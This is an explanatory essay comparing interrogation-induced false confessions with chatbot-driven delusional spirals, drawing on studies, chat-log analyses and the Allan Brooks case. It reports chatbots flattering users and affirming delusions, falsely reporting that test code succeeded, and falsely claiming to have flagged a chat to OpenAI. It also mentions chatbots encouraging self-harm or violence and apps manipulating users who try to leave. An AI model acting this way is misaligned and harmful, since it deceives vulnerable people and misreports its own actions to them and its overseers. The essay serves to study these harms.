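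In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors significantly impaired memory, especially among people who identified strongly with the police. Asking readers to look for mistakes, or showing them body-camera footage, largely reduced the harm. The study supports the general point that AI-made errors can distort memory, but because participants only read a report, it does not show that conversation makes the effect worse.

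### From a tattoo to a life story

Few people watching a robbery would have a strong memory of whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, so they can easily accept that he did without changing anything else they believe. To develop a false autobiography, a person has to accept an event that should have affected the rest of his life, and keep believing it when other memories do not fit. None of these chatbot experiments tried to produce a false autobiography.

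The best evidence that conversation can create false memories comes from Shaw and Porter's study, which used a human interviewer but shares some features with regular chatbot use. The students returned each week to someone friendly and encouraging who knew a few true things about them. A chatbot that stores notes from past chats may also have a record of where its user grew up and his friends' names, and could work these details into a scene he has only imagined. But unlike the interviewer, it does not usually claim to have a parent's testimony or tell the user to picture the scene every night. Without such pressure, it would probably produce fewer false memories, unless the user already suspected that something had happened.

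In *Hallucinating with AI* (preprint 2025, journal publication 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler describes this kind of joint construction more generally. She argues that a user and an AI can hallucinate together. People often use the word "hallucinate" for a chatbot's production of false statements, and picture the user as either believing the error or noticing it. Osler also applies it to what the two do jointly, drawing on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking and remembering can be spread across a person and the tools they rely on.

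On this view, someone who uses a chatbot to recall and make sense of his life has made it part of how he remembers. Its errors can then enter his memory, and it can affirm and develop false ideas he already had. A diary can preserve a mistake too, but it cannot agree with its owner or add to the story. Osler thinks a chatbot is unusually good at sustaining a false belief because it is both a tool for thinking and something like another person in the conversation.

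Her paper is a philosophical argument, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. It does fit the interrogation transcripts well, which show that a false story can develop without either party inventing all of it. But someone who thinks that beliefs and memories exist only in a person's head could accept that description and still say that only the user has the delusion, while the chatbot merely supplied some of the material.

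## How agreement and presumption strengthen a belief

A detective usually starts an interrogation believing that the suspect is guilty, and the suspect starts by denying it. A chatbot starts a conversation with no view of the user's idea, and its replies mostly follow the user's lead. Despite this difference, in both situations each side's words shape what the other says next, and a false belief can grow stronger with every exchange.

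### Questions that presume guilt

John Reid became famous for getting Darrel Parker to confess to raping and murdering his wife. Parker was innocent, as The Intercept recounts, and eventually won a $500,000 settlement. An interrogator who is sure of a suspect's guilt has little reason to stop when the suspect denies it, and such certainty is common. *I think you did it!*, a study of how innocent suspects respond to presumed guilt, cites a 1992 analysis of 1,067 British police interviews, which found that interviewers were already certain of the suspect's guilt in 73% of them. Many of those suspects may well have been guilty, so the figure doesn't measure how often the police were wrong.

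*Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, 2003) tested the effects of presuming guilt. The researchers paired 104 psychology students as interrogators and suspects. Only some of the suspects had committed a mock theft. The researchers led some interrogators to think most suspects were guilty, and the rest to think most were innocent.

Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presupposed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They did so especially when the suspect was innocent, perhaps because innocent students kept denying the theft. Another 78 students, who listened to recordings of the sessions, thought suspects sounded more defensive and somewhat more guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt. The listeners didn't allow enough for how the questioning had affected the suspects.

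An interrogator can therefore produce the behaviour that he takes as proof. He asks hostile questions, the suspect becomes defensive, and the defensiveness seems to justify more hostile questions. Later experiments with laypeople and police officers, which Kassin and colleagues cite in their review, support this sequence. The original experiment had only 13 pairs in each of its four groups, and it measured what interrogators and listeners believed, not whether any suspect began to doubt his innocence. It helps explain why a detective grows more certain and keeps pressing, but that is only part of what happened to Peter Reilly or Edgar Garrett.

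### Sympathy that implies more than it states

Questioners can get false statements without being hostile. *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005), which introduced the cheating procedure, found that minimization and an open offer of leniency each drew more false confessions from innocent students. Minimizing remarks had a similar effect to the offer even though they promise nothing.

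A 1991 study by Kassin and McNall suggests that people infer a promise of leniency even when the detective doesn't make one. Participants read one of three versions of a real murder interrogation. In one, the detective promised leniency in return for a confession. In another he blamed the victim, and in the third he did neither. People who read the version that blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence than those who read the third version. Kassin and colleagues connect this inference with ordinary language comprehension, in which people who hear that a flimsy shelf "weakened" under a load of books often remember later that it broke.

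Listeners may not notice any pressure. In a 2021 study by Fallon and Snook, participants inferred leniency from minimization but still judged the tactic respectful, ethical and harmless. A detective told Brendan Dassey, a Wisconsin prisoner whose murder confession many researchers distrust, that it was not his fault and that he had done nothing wrong. Shortly after agreeing to confess, Dassey asked whether he would be back at school in time for a project.

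Rapport, a friendly and trusting relationship between questioner and suspect, may strengthen the effect. Vallano and colleagues found in 2022 that minimization was particularly effective at eliciting confessions when interviewers had built rapport first. However, that finding concerns confessions in general, and a Japanese experiment suggests that rapport without misleading tactics carries little risk of false confession. In Wachi, Kuraishi and colleagues' *Effects of rapport building on confessions in an experimental paradigm* (2018), experienced police officers interviewed 234 men about whether they had broken a rule. Of the 114 who had broken it, 74 confessed, while none of the innocent men did.

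Warmth therefore seems to do harm mainly when it comes with a misleading message. Minimization gets people to comply largely by making the consequences of confessing seem less serious. The experiments provide little evidence that it convinces anyone they are guilty.

People may infer unstated claims from chatbots, as they do from interrogators. A chatbot that calls an idea "fascinating" or "profound" has not said that it is true, but the user may take it that way. The computer scientist Jared Moore, who has studied the chat logs of people in delusional spirals, told Stanford (2026) that chatbots often reframe a user's delusional thoughts in a positive light and dismiss counterevidence. A detective who develops a theme also recasts a crime in a better light, but he does so to make it easier to admit, whereas the chatbot's reply makes an idea easier to believe.

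### Who brings the idea

In an interrogation, the detective introduces the false belief and the suspect resists it, whereas with a chatbot, the user often introduces the belief and the chatbot agrees. This is the main difference between the two settings. It means the user only has to become more certain of something he already suspected or hoped, while a suspect has to give up something he was sure of.

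It is unclear how often a false idea comes from the chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes his case but does not say whether he or the chatbot first mentioned a false universe.

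Chat logs could show whether the user or the chatbot introduced a belief, and *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, gives a partial answer. In the conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages. These percentages don't establish who introduced the delusions, because a chatbot can elaborate at length on something its user mentioned once, and the analysis did not count which side raised each idea first. Some of the conversations also seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and only gradually become sincere, which makes it hard to say that either side introduced the belief.

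Whether the user or the chatbot first suggests a belief, the user, like a suspect, may hear no independent opinion of it, because the chatbot's answers depend on what the user has said.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy comes partly from training. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate sample replies, and developers use the ratings to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that raters have ordinary human biases, such as preferring information that fits what they already think and enjoying validation. A model trained on their ratings can therefore learn to validate people whether or not they are right.

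Training a chatbot to be more empathetic can make this worse. Dohnány and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such training made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give incorrect information and validate users' mistakes. As with minimization, the warmth is hard to separate from the misleading message.

### What five endorsements are worth

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that his new theory is right. He describes it to a chatbot, which endorses it. How much more confident should he become?

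It depends on how much more often the chatbot endorses right theories than wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be written like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of an endorsement if the theory is right ÷ chance of an endorsement if it is wrong)

If the user assumes that the chatbot endorses right theories twice as often as wrong ones, each endorsement doubles his odds that his theory is right. Five endorsements multiply those odds by 32, raising them from 1 to 9 (10%) to 32 to 9 (about 78%).

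Now suppose the chatbot actually endorses every theory. An endorsement is then equally likely whether the theory is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the probability stays at 10% however many endorsements it gives. If the chatbot instead endorsed 95% of right theories and 90% of wrong ones, five endorsements would justify raising the probability from 10% to only about 13%.

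The user's arithmetic was correct, and his mistake was about the source. Richard Lapointe made a similar one when he trusted the detectives' evidence.

The example also assumes that each endorsement is an independent judgment. In a real conversation, earlier endorsements make later ones more likely, so the fifth partly repeats the first four. Even with a discerning chatbot, five endorsements in one chat are weaker evidence than five from separate experts.

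### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

Chandra and colleagues turned this problem into a mathematical model and simulated it. A user is unsure which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more he believes a claim, the more likely he is to voice it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
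3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is impartial, it picks at random and reports truthfully. If it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule to the report and updates his belief.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

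In the basic version, the user takes the chatbot to be impartial. Each report then shifts his odds by a factor of 1.5 toward the claim it supports, because a piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. He reaches 99% certainty in the false claim once he has heard twelve more reports for it than against it. If an early report happens to support the false claim, he becomes more likely to voice it, and a sycophantic reply then supports it again. Some simulated users quickly became sure of the truth, while others became equally sure of the false claim.

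With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when all replies were, half of the users ended up certain of the false claim. The sycophantic chatbot only supported whatever the user had just said, without any aim of convincing them. A chatbot that made up evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors were unrelated to the users' opinions.

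### A truthful chatbot and a warned user

Two obvious remedies are to stop the chatbot from inventing facts and to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated both. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but has to estimate, during the conversation, how often this one is sycophantic.

| | Chatbot can invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User thinks it is impartial | Spirals rise with sycophancy, up to half of all conversations | Fewer spirals, but significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from 10% sycophancy |
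| User knows it may be sycophantic | Far fewer spirals, but significantly more than with an impartial chatbot at 10–50% sycophancy | Fewer than for an unwarned user, but significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from 20% sycophancy |

A chatbot that says only true things can still strengthen a false belief by choosing which truths to report. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, and a sycophantic chatbot will report that piece. An impartial chatbot would report misleading evidence only 40% of the time. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found a similar effect in real people, whose belief in conspiracy theories rose even in the most accurate conversations.

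Warnings worked best against extreme sycophancy. If the chatbot agrees with nearly everything, the warned user soon notices and stops learning from it, so their belief stays near 50%, much as the person in the worked example should stay at 10%. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect. Sycophancy is even harder to detect when the chatbot selects only true statements, and for warned users such a chatbot was more dangerous than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how he chooses his evidence.

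The simulated result for the unwarned user is striking but not very surprising, since he reasons perfectly from false assumptions about the chatbot. The warned user's assumptions are correct, which limits how often he can be misled. If he starts at 50% and correctly allows for every degree of sycophancy, he can reach 99% certainty in a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, on average across those degrees, because a higher rate would mean he was overconfident. This risk is small for each person, but it could still affect many people if a billion use chatbots.

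The model's user also never talks to a friend or reads a newspaper. Detectives impose this kind of isolation on suspects, but chatbot users only sometimes reach it. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as the best that could be expected of real people, but a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would be safer despite reasoning worse.

### Who influences whom in real chat logs

The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, while a real one also responds to its own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues found that this mattered most in their logs of 390,447 messages from 19 users. Most of the logs came through a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them.

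An AI system labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely. This effect fades, but it adds to the effect of any new delusional messages that arrive before it has gone. The model has four paths of influence: the chatbot on the user, the user on the chatbot, and each of them on their own later messages.

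To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, the researchers refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user. The refitted model explained the conversations significantly less well. This counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed delusions that would have developed in the same way without them.

| Path of influence | Time for one message's effect to halve | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | How long built-up influence persisted |
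|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.5 turns | About 3 times | 17 messages |
| User on himself | 2.4 turns | About 1.5 times | 10 messages |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 turns | About 1.5 times | 9 messages |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 turns | About 1.3 times | 4 messages |

A user's delusional message had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on the user, but it faded so fast that after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was greater. A single remark from a user could set off a delusional reply, and after that the chatbot's own replies did the most to keep the subject going.

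A chatbot starts without a detective's presumption of guilt, but once it has endorsed an idea, its earlier replies work like a presumption. Public discussion mostly blames sycophancy for delusional spirals. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot that no longer flattered its user could still prolong a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier mistake.

The evidence has limits. Nobody assigned users to different chatbots, so the model shows only that one kind of message tends to precede another. Some of the same pattern could appear just because the user and the chatbot stayed on one topic. The labels were also imperfect. About a third of the user messages that the AI system marked as delusional were not delusional according to a majority of three human raters. The effects last for a few turns, while the beliefs that disrupted these people's lives lasted much longer. The model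 also describes what people typed, which is only an indirect sign of how firmly they believed it. These 19 people had severe episodes, so the estimates may not apply to ordinary users.

### Mutual amplification

Dohnány and colleagues offer the best-known explanation of how such a loop starts. A user tells a chatbot about a worry, for example that his coworkers are plotting against him. The chatbot validates the worry in fluent, confident language because it is sycophantic and tends to adapt to the conversation. The user is inclined to accept support for what he already thinks, and may see the chatbot as a knowledgeable friend. He returns with a stronger version of the worry, which becomes part of the conversation history and shapes the next reply. Dohnány and colleagues call the result a "single-person echo chamber", because the user hears his own interpretation back as if someone else had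 reached it independently.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each to illustrate how a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both sides, and every conversation began with the user wondering whether his team had deliberately left him out of lunch. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and the chatbots had personas that ranged from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. Each side's paranoia predicted the other's in its next message. But no people took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia, so the simulation shows only that such a loop is possible between two copies of a language model. Dohnány and colleagues call many parts of their proposal speculative, although two of them report seeing similar dynamics in patients at British mental health clinics.

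The loop's name comes from *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison is more figurative than accurate. In the classic description, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone close to them who has no such illness. Treating the chatbot as the source would mean attributing psychosis to a machine. The latest diagnostic manuals also no longer list the condition separately.

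The objection is fair about diagnosis, but it does not affect the proposed mechanism, a loop that needs only two sides that respond to each other. Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand. The detective and the defensive suspect also form such a loop, and neither is considered psychotic.

### How agreement affects people's certainty

Experiments can show whether agreement makes real people more certain, which models and simulations cannot. Dohnány and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, whose title gives its result. In Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment, robbery witnesses were also more confident in errors that a chatbot had affirmed, although it had repeated the false details as well.

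Dohnány and colleagues report that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. The person in the worked example who counts each endorsement as doubling the odds makes this mistake. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some users who noticed the flattery grew sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Others thought the agreement was valid, or even welcome. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, as did Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, but both continued to spiral.

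The simulated user automatically discounts what he hears once he learns of the sycophancy. Torres and Brooks show that real people may not, perhaps because by then both had other reasons to want the belief to be true.

It is less clear whether affection for a chatbot makes its agreement more persuasive. In one study using general knowledge questions, people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less strongly. A chatbot's agreement may therefore persuade a user more if he sees it as an expert than if he sees it as a friend.

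### How ChatGPT came to confess

In 2026 Paul Heaton, the academic director of a criminal justice centre at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, spent a weekend using interrogation tactics on ChatGPT. According to The Intercept, he accused it of hacking his email and sending text messages to his contacts, which it could not have done.

ChatGPT denied the accusation. Heaton tried bargaining, telling it that things would go better if it confessed, but it still denied it. He then lied about evidence, claiming that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him about a design flaw that made the hacking possible. ChatGPT's replies now indicated that the hacking was impossible but that it couldn't disprove his claims. Finally, Heaton drafted a confession and adjusted the wording until ChatGPT endorsed it.

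The final statement said that OpenAI had investigated and found that one of its systems sent the messages, and added, "I accept this conclusion." OpenAI had made no such finding. Like Lapointe's statement, it accepted guilt based on someone else's evidence and included no memory of the act. Heaton had supplied the evidence and then most of the words, as detectives do when they contaminate a confession.

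Kassin, whom the article quotes, asks who isn't vulnerable if even ChatGPT can be led to confess without stress, fatigue or lack of sleep. But the exercise is weak evidence about how people come to confess. A chatbot may be easier to lead into a confession than a person, because its training favours agreement, and Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to abandon a position when a user challenges it. The exercise was also a single informal trial by someone who kept changing his approach until he got the result he wanted. It doesn't show how often this would work, or whether a polite request to sign the same statement would have worked just as well.

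It is more useful as an illustration of what a chatbot user can do without meaning to. Heaton knew that his claims were false, but suppose a user sincerely believes his theory and the chatbot at first points out an error. He insists, says that a physicist friend has checked the calculation, and asks the chatbot to agree to a summary in his own words. The chatbot cannot check what the friend said, so it replies that if the calculation is right, the result would be important. The user may forget the "if". He may also find the agreement more convincing because it came after resistance, even though the chatbot has only repeated his own claim. He has taken the detective's role by presuming the answer and pressing until he gets it, and he is also the one who ends up believing it.

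## What long chatbot conversations show

A chatbot conversation leaves a written record, unlike most of the interrogations that led to proven false confessions. Some users who came to believe something false have given their logs to researchers and journalists. The logs show when a belief appeared, who encouraged it and how the chatbot answered the user's doubts.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

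*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* used almost the same logs for its model of mutual influence, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Some participants answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. The researchers left out logs in which they saw no sign of delusions, so the study describes conversations that went badly and can't show how they differ from those of equally heavy users who weren't harmed. One participant accounts for 31% of the messages.

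Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Several conversations began with an ordinary task. One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

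The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each for one kind of message. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a code, and a high enough score counted as a match.

| Kind of message | Sender | Share of that sender's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Shows delusional thinking | User | 15.5% |
| Presents the chatbot as sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% |
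| Gives the user or the conversation grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% |
| Restates what the user said | Chatbot | 36.3% |
| Claims that other people admire the user | Chatbot | 3.6% |
| Any sign of sycophancy | Chatbot | Over 70% or over 80% (the paper gives both) |

The sycophancy figure is less damning than it looks because it includes messages that only restate the user's point, as an attentive listener might. The 37.5% figure is stronger evidence because repeatedly describing a user's ideas as historic goes well beyond restating them.

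To check Gemini's labels, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves. Gemini agreed with their majority verdict 78% of the time, and its errors were mostly matches that the majority had rejected. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, Gemini found 49 matches and the human majority found 25. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too high, though the error varied from code to code.

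Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, so those counts are more reliable. Soon after the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged self-harm in about 10%. After the 82 violent messages, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%.

### Which messages go with longer conversations

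Moore and colleagues also tested which messages predicted that a conversation would last longer, allowing for how far into the conversation each message came. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, overstated its abilities or gave the user's ideas grand significance.

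These messages may keep people talking, but a user who is already attached to the chatbot is also more likely both to declare his love and to stay. The chatbot often followed the user's lead: after a user expressed romantic interest, it was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots that do or don't express affection.

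There is some evidence that chatbots can make it harder for users to leave a conversation. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which companion apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave.

A chat log doesn't show what the user did after the conversation. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral, many of whom also supplied chat logs. They had often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on a large theory. Some publicized their work, contacted strangers or sought patents, and some lost sleep or money. These actions are better evidence of belief than anything in the logs. The team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, also reports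 that some participants rejected their families' concerns, which suggests that their isolation was partly self-imposed.

### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT. He had no history of mental illness. The fullest account is *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next. Its reporters, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, had his complete chat history. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

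Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began when his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. The discussion moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks this was the turning point. Until then the answers had been fairly plain and accurate, and afterwards they became flattering.

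Brooks was sceptical at first. Eight hours after his first question, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He hadn't finished high school, which was a good reason for doubt, but ChatGPT listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Brooks then asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote computer programs to test whether his mathematics could break standard encryption. When they made little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded, and Brooks could not tell. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the reporters, said it blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings.

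Breaking encryption would threaten the world's banks, so after this supposed success Brooks sent warnings, drafted by ChatGPT, to security experts and government agencies. Only one person replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. Eventually he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT, which said after a long exchange that the work was not real.

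### What the case shares with an interrogation

Brooks spent 300 hours in 21 days talking with the chatbot. That is an average of 14 hours a day, as long as Edgar Garrett's entire interrogation. Brooks skipped meals, and he went to bed late and got up early to continue the conversation, so he was also short of sleep.

ChatGPT's invented test results functioned as a false-evidence ploy, although nobody had planned them. ChatGPT also offered a false outside check. Nolan (2025), in Fortune's Chinese edition, reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI when it had not. Brooks was trying to check the story, but his answer came from the source he was trying to check. The same thing happened to Roman Zadorov when he asked his cellmate whether police invent evidence,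 not knowing that the cellmate was a detective.

Adler also ran the transcript through automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. As in the chat-log study, software assigned these labels and may have applied them too readily, but the results fit what the reporters found.

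Brooks was less isolated than a suspect. He told his friends about the discovery from the start, and they got drawn in too. His best friend replied, "You might be onto something!" But his friends had heard the story from Brooks, who had heard it from ChatGPT, so their agreement added no independent evidence. After the warning about surveillance, Brooks told his best friend not to mention it to anyone.

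Brooks's conversation lacked other parts of an interrogation. Nobody accused him of anything or kept him in a room, and the claim was not about his own past. A suspect who gives in to a detective accepts something terrible about himself, whereas Brooks was offered riches and importance. The only threat came late in the conversation and gave him a reason to continue.

### How a long history changes a chatbot's replies

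Gemini may have dismissed Brooks's discovery because it had not taken part in the conversation that produced it. The reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of up to 20 messages from that conversation and asked for the next reply. At every point tested, both models encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. So Gemini dismissed the discovery when Brooks described it in a first message, but supported it when the earlier messages already did.

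Agreement in the conversation history makes more agreement likely, and a long history can override a model's safety training. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the conversation with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model copies it. A user in a delusional spiral may accidentally do something similar.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models. A researcher first played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn user, in a conversation with an early version of GPT-5, which helped convince "Lee" that reality was a simulation. Each of the five models then replied to a worrying message, such as one about stopping psychiatric medication, after receiving none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting the delusion, and for safety, such as questioning it or suggesting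 help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change (already risky without one) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose, safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell, safety rose |

GPT-4o denied that it was conscious when it had no conversation history, but called itself "an emergent mind" after all 116 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 treated the same history as a sign that the user was unwell. GPT-5.2 apologized for not having redirected him earlier, although another model had written those replies. A long history therefore does not necessarily weaken a chatbot's safeguards, but the experiment used only one invented conversation and, in nearly every case, a single reply to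 each message.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5, on 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each model read a stretch up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another AI system then checked the reply for 16 behaviours from the earlier chat-log study.

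The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86% of the replies tested for it. GPT-5.4 did so in 16%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64% and Grok 4.20 in about 70%. But the researchers had picked these stretches of conversation because the original replies were bad, so almost any new attempt would look better. When GPT-4o itself answered the same messages again, it showed delusional behaviour in only 50% of its replies. GPT-5.4's 16% is still a large improvement on that fairer baseline. Newer and larger models were not better in every respect. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

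Longer conversation histories made the chatbots' replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour in the replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies had shown it.

GPT-5.4 became more likely to show delusional behaviour with a longer history, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became safer. The histories may explain the difference. Lee's conversation escalated steadily and contained many obvious symptoms for a cautious model to respond to. In real conversations, a false idea may appear among hundreds of messages about other things. If that explains the difference, the results from real conversations are the better guide to ordinary use. Even those results may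 be too favourable, because DelusionEval did not include the memory that many chatbots keep between chats.

These replies are also hard to judge. Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). One rater first thought GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion because its language was so elaborate, but on a closer reading found that it was only repeating itself. Another rater noticed a single sentence that both redirected the user and reinforced his belief.

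A third approach is to study the user's side of the conversation. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, had a language model imitate Reddit users and talk with GPT-5 and two small models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B, for 34 turns. Some of these users had often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. Their simulated versions used more delusion-related language as the conversation went on, while the others' use of it stayed stable or fell. The rise was much smaller when the chatbot received a running score of this language and could adjust its replies, which suggests that its replies contributed to the rise. But no real person took part, and some of the forums were about daydreaming or feeling detached from oneself, which are not delusions.

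These experiments point to a difference from interrogation. As the hours pass, a suspect gets tired and his judgment weakens, but the detective's aim stays the same. By the third week, a chatbot user may also be tired, and the chatbot may be less likely to object than it was on the first day, so this safeguard can fail along with the user's judgment. The chatbot's caution can return in a new chat, as Gemini's first reply to Brooks shows, provided that stored memory doesn't carry over the old conversation.

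### How common such episodes are

Nobody knows how many people have had such an episode. The broadest published figure is OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Nicholls and colleagues report that a 2026 study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues found comparable rates of severe "reality distortion potential".

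Neither figure measures how many people a chatbot made ill, because many users would have delusions anyway. The definitions are also broad, and the two companies' chatbots were measured differently. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. The OpenAI figure could also miss people like Brooks if the company's software did not flag a conversation about mathematics as a sign of mania.

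The number is much smaller in psychiatrists' case notes. According to Moore and colleagues, Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients in a large set of these notes whose mental health may have been harmed by a chatbot. The count includes only people who saw a psychiatrist and mentioned a chatbot, and whose psychiatrist wrote it down.

The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. Chandra and colleagues cite reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports that people had sent to the project about themselves or someone they knew. Clinicians judged that 102 (55%) described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious.

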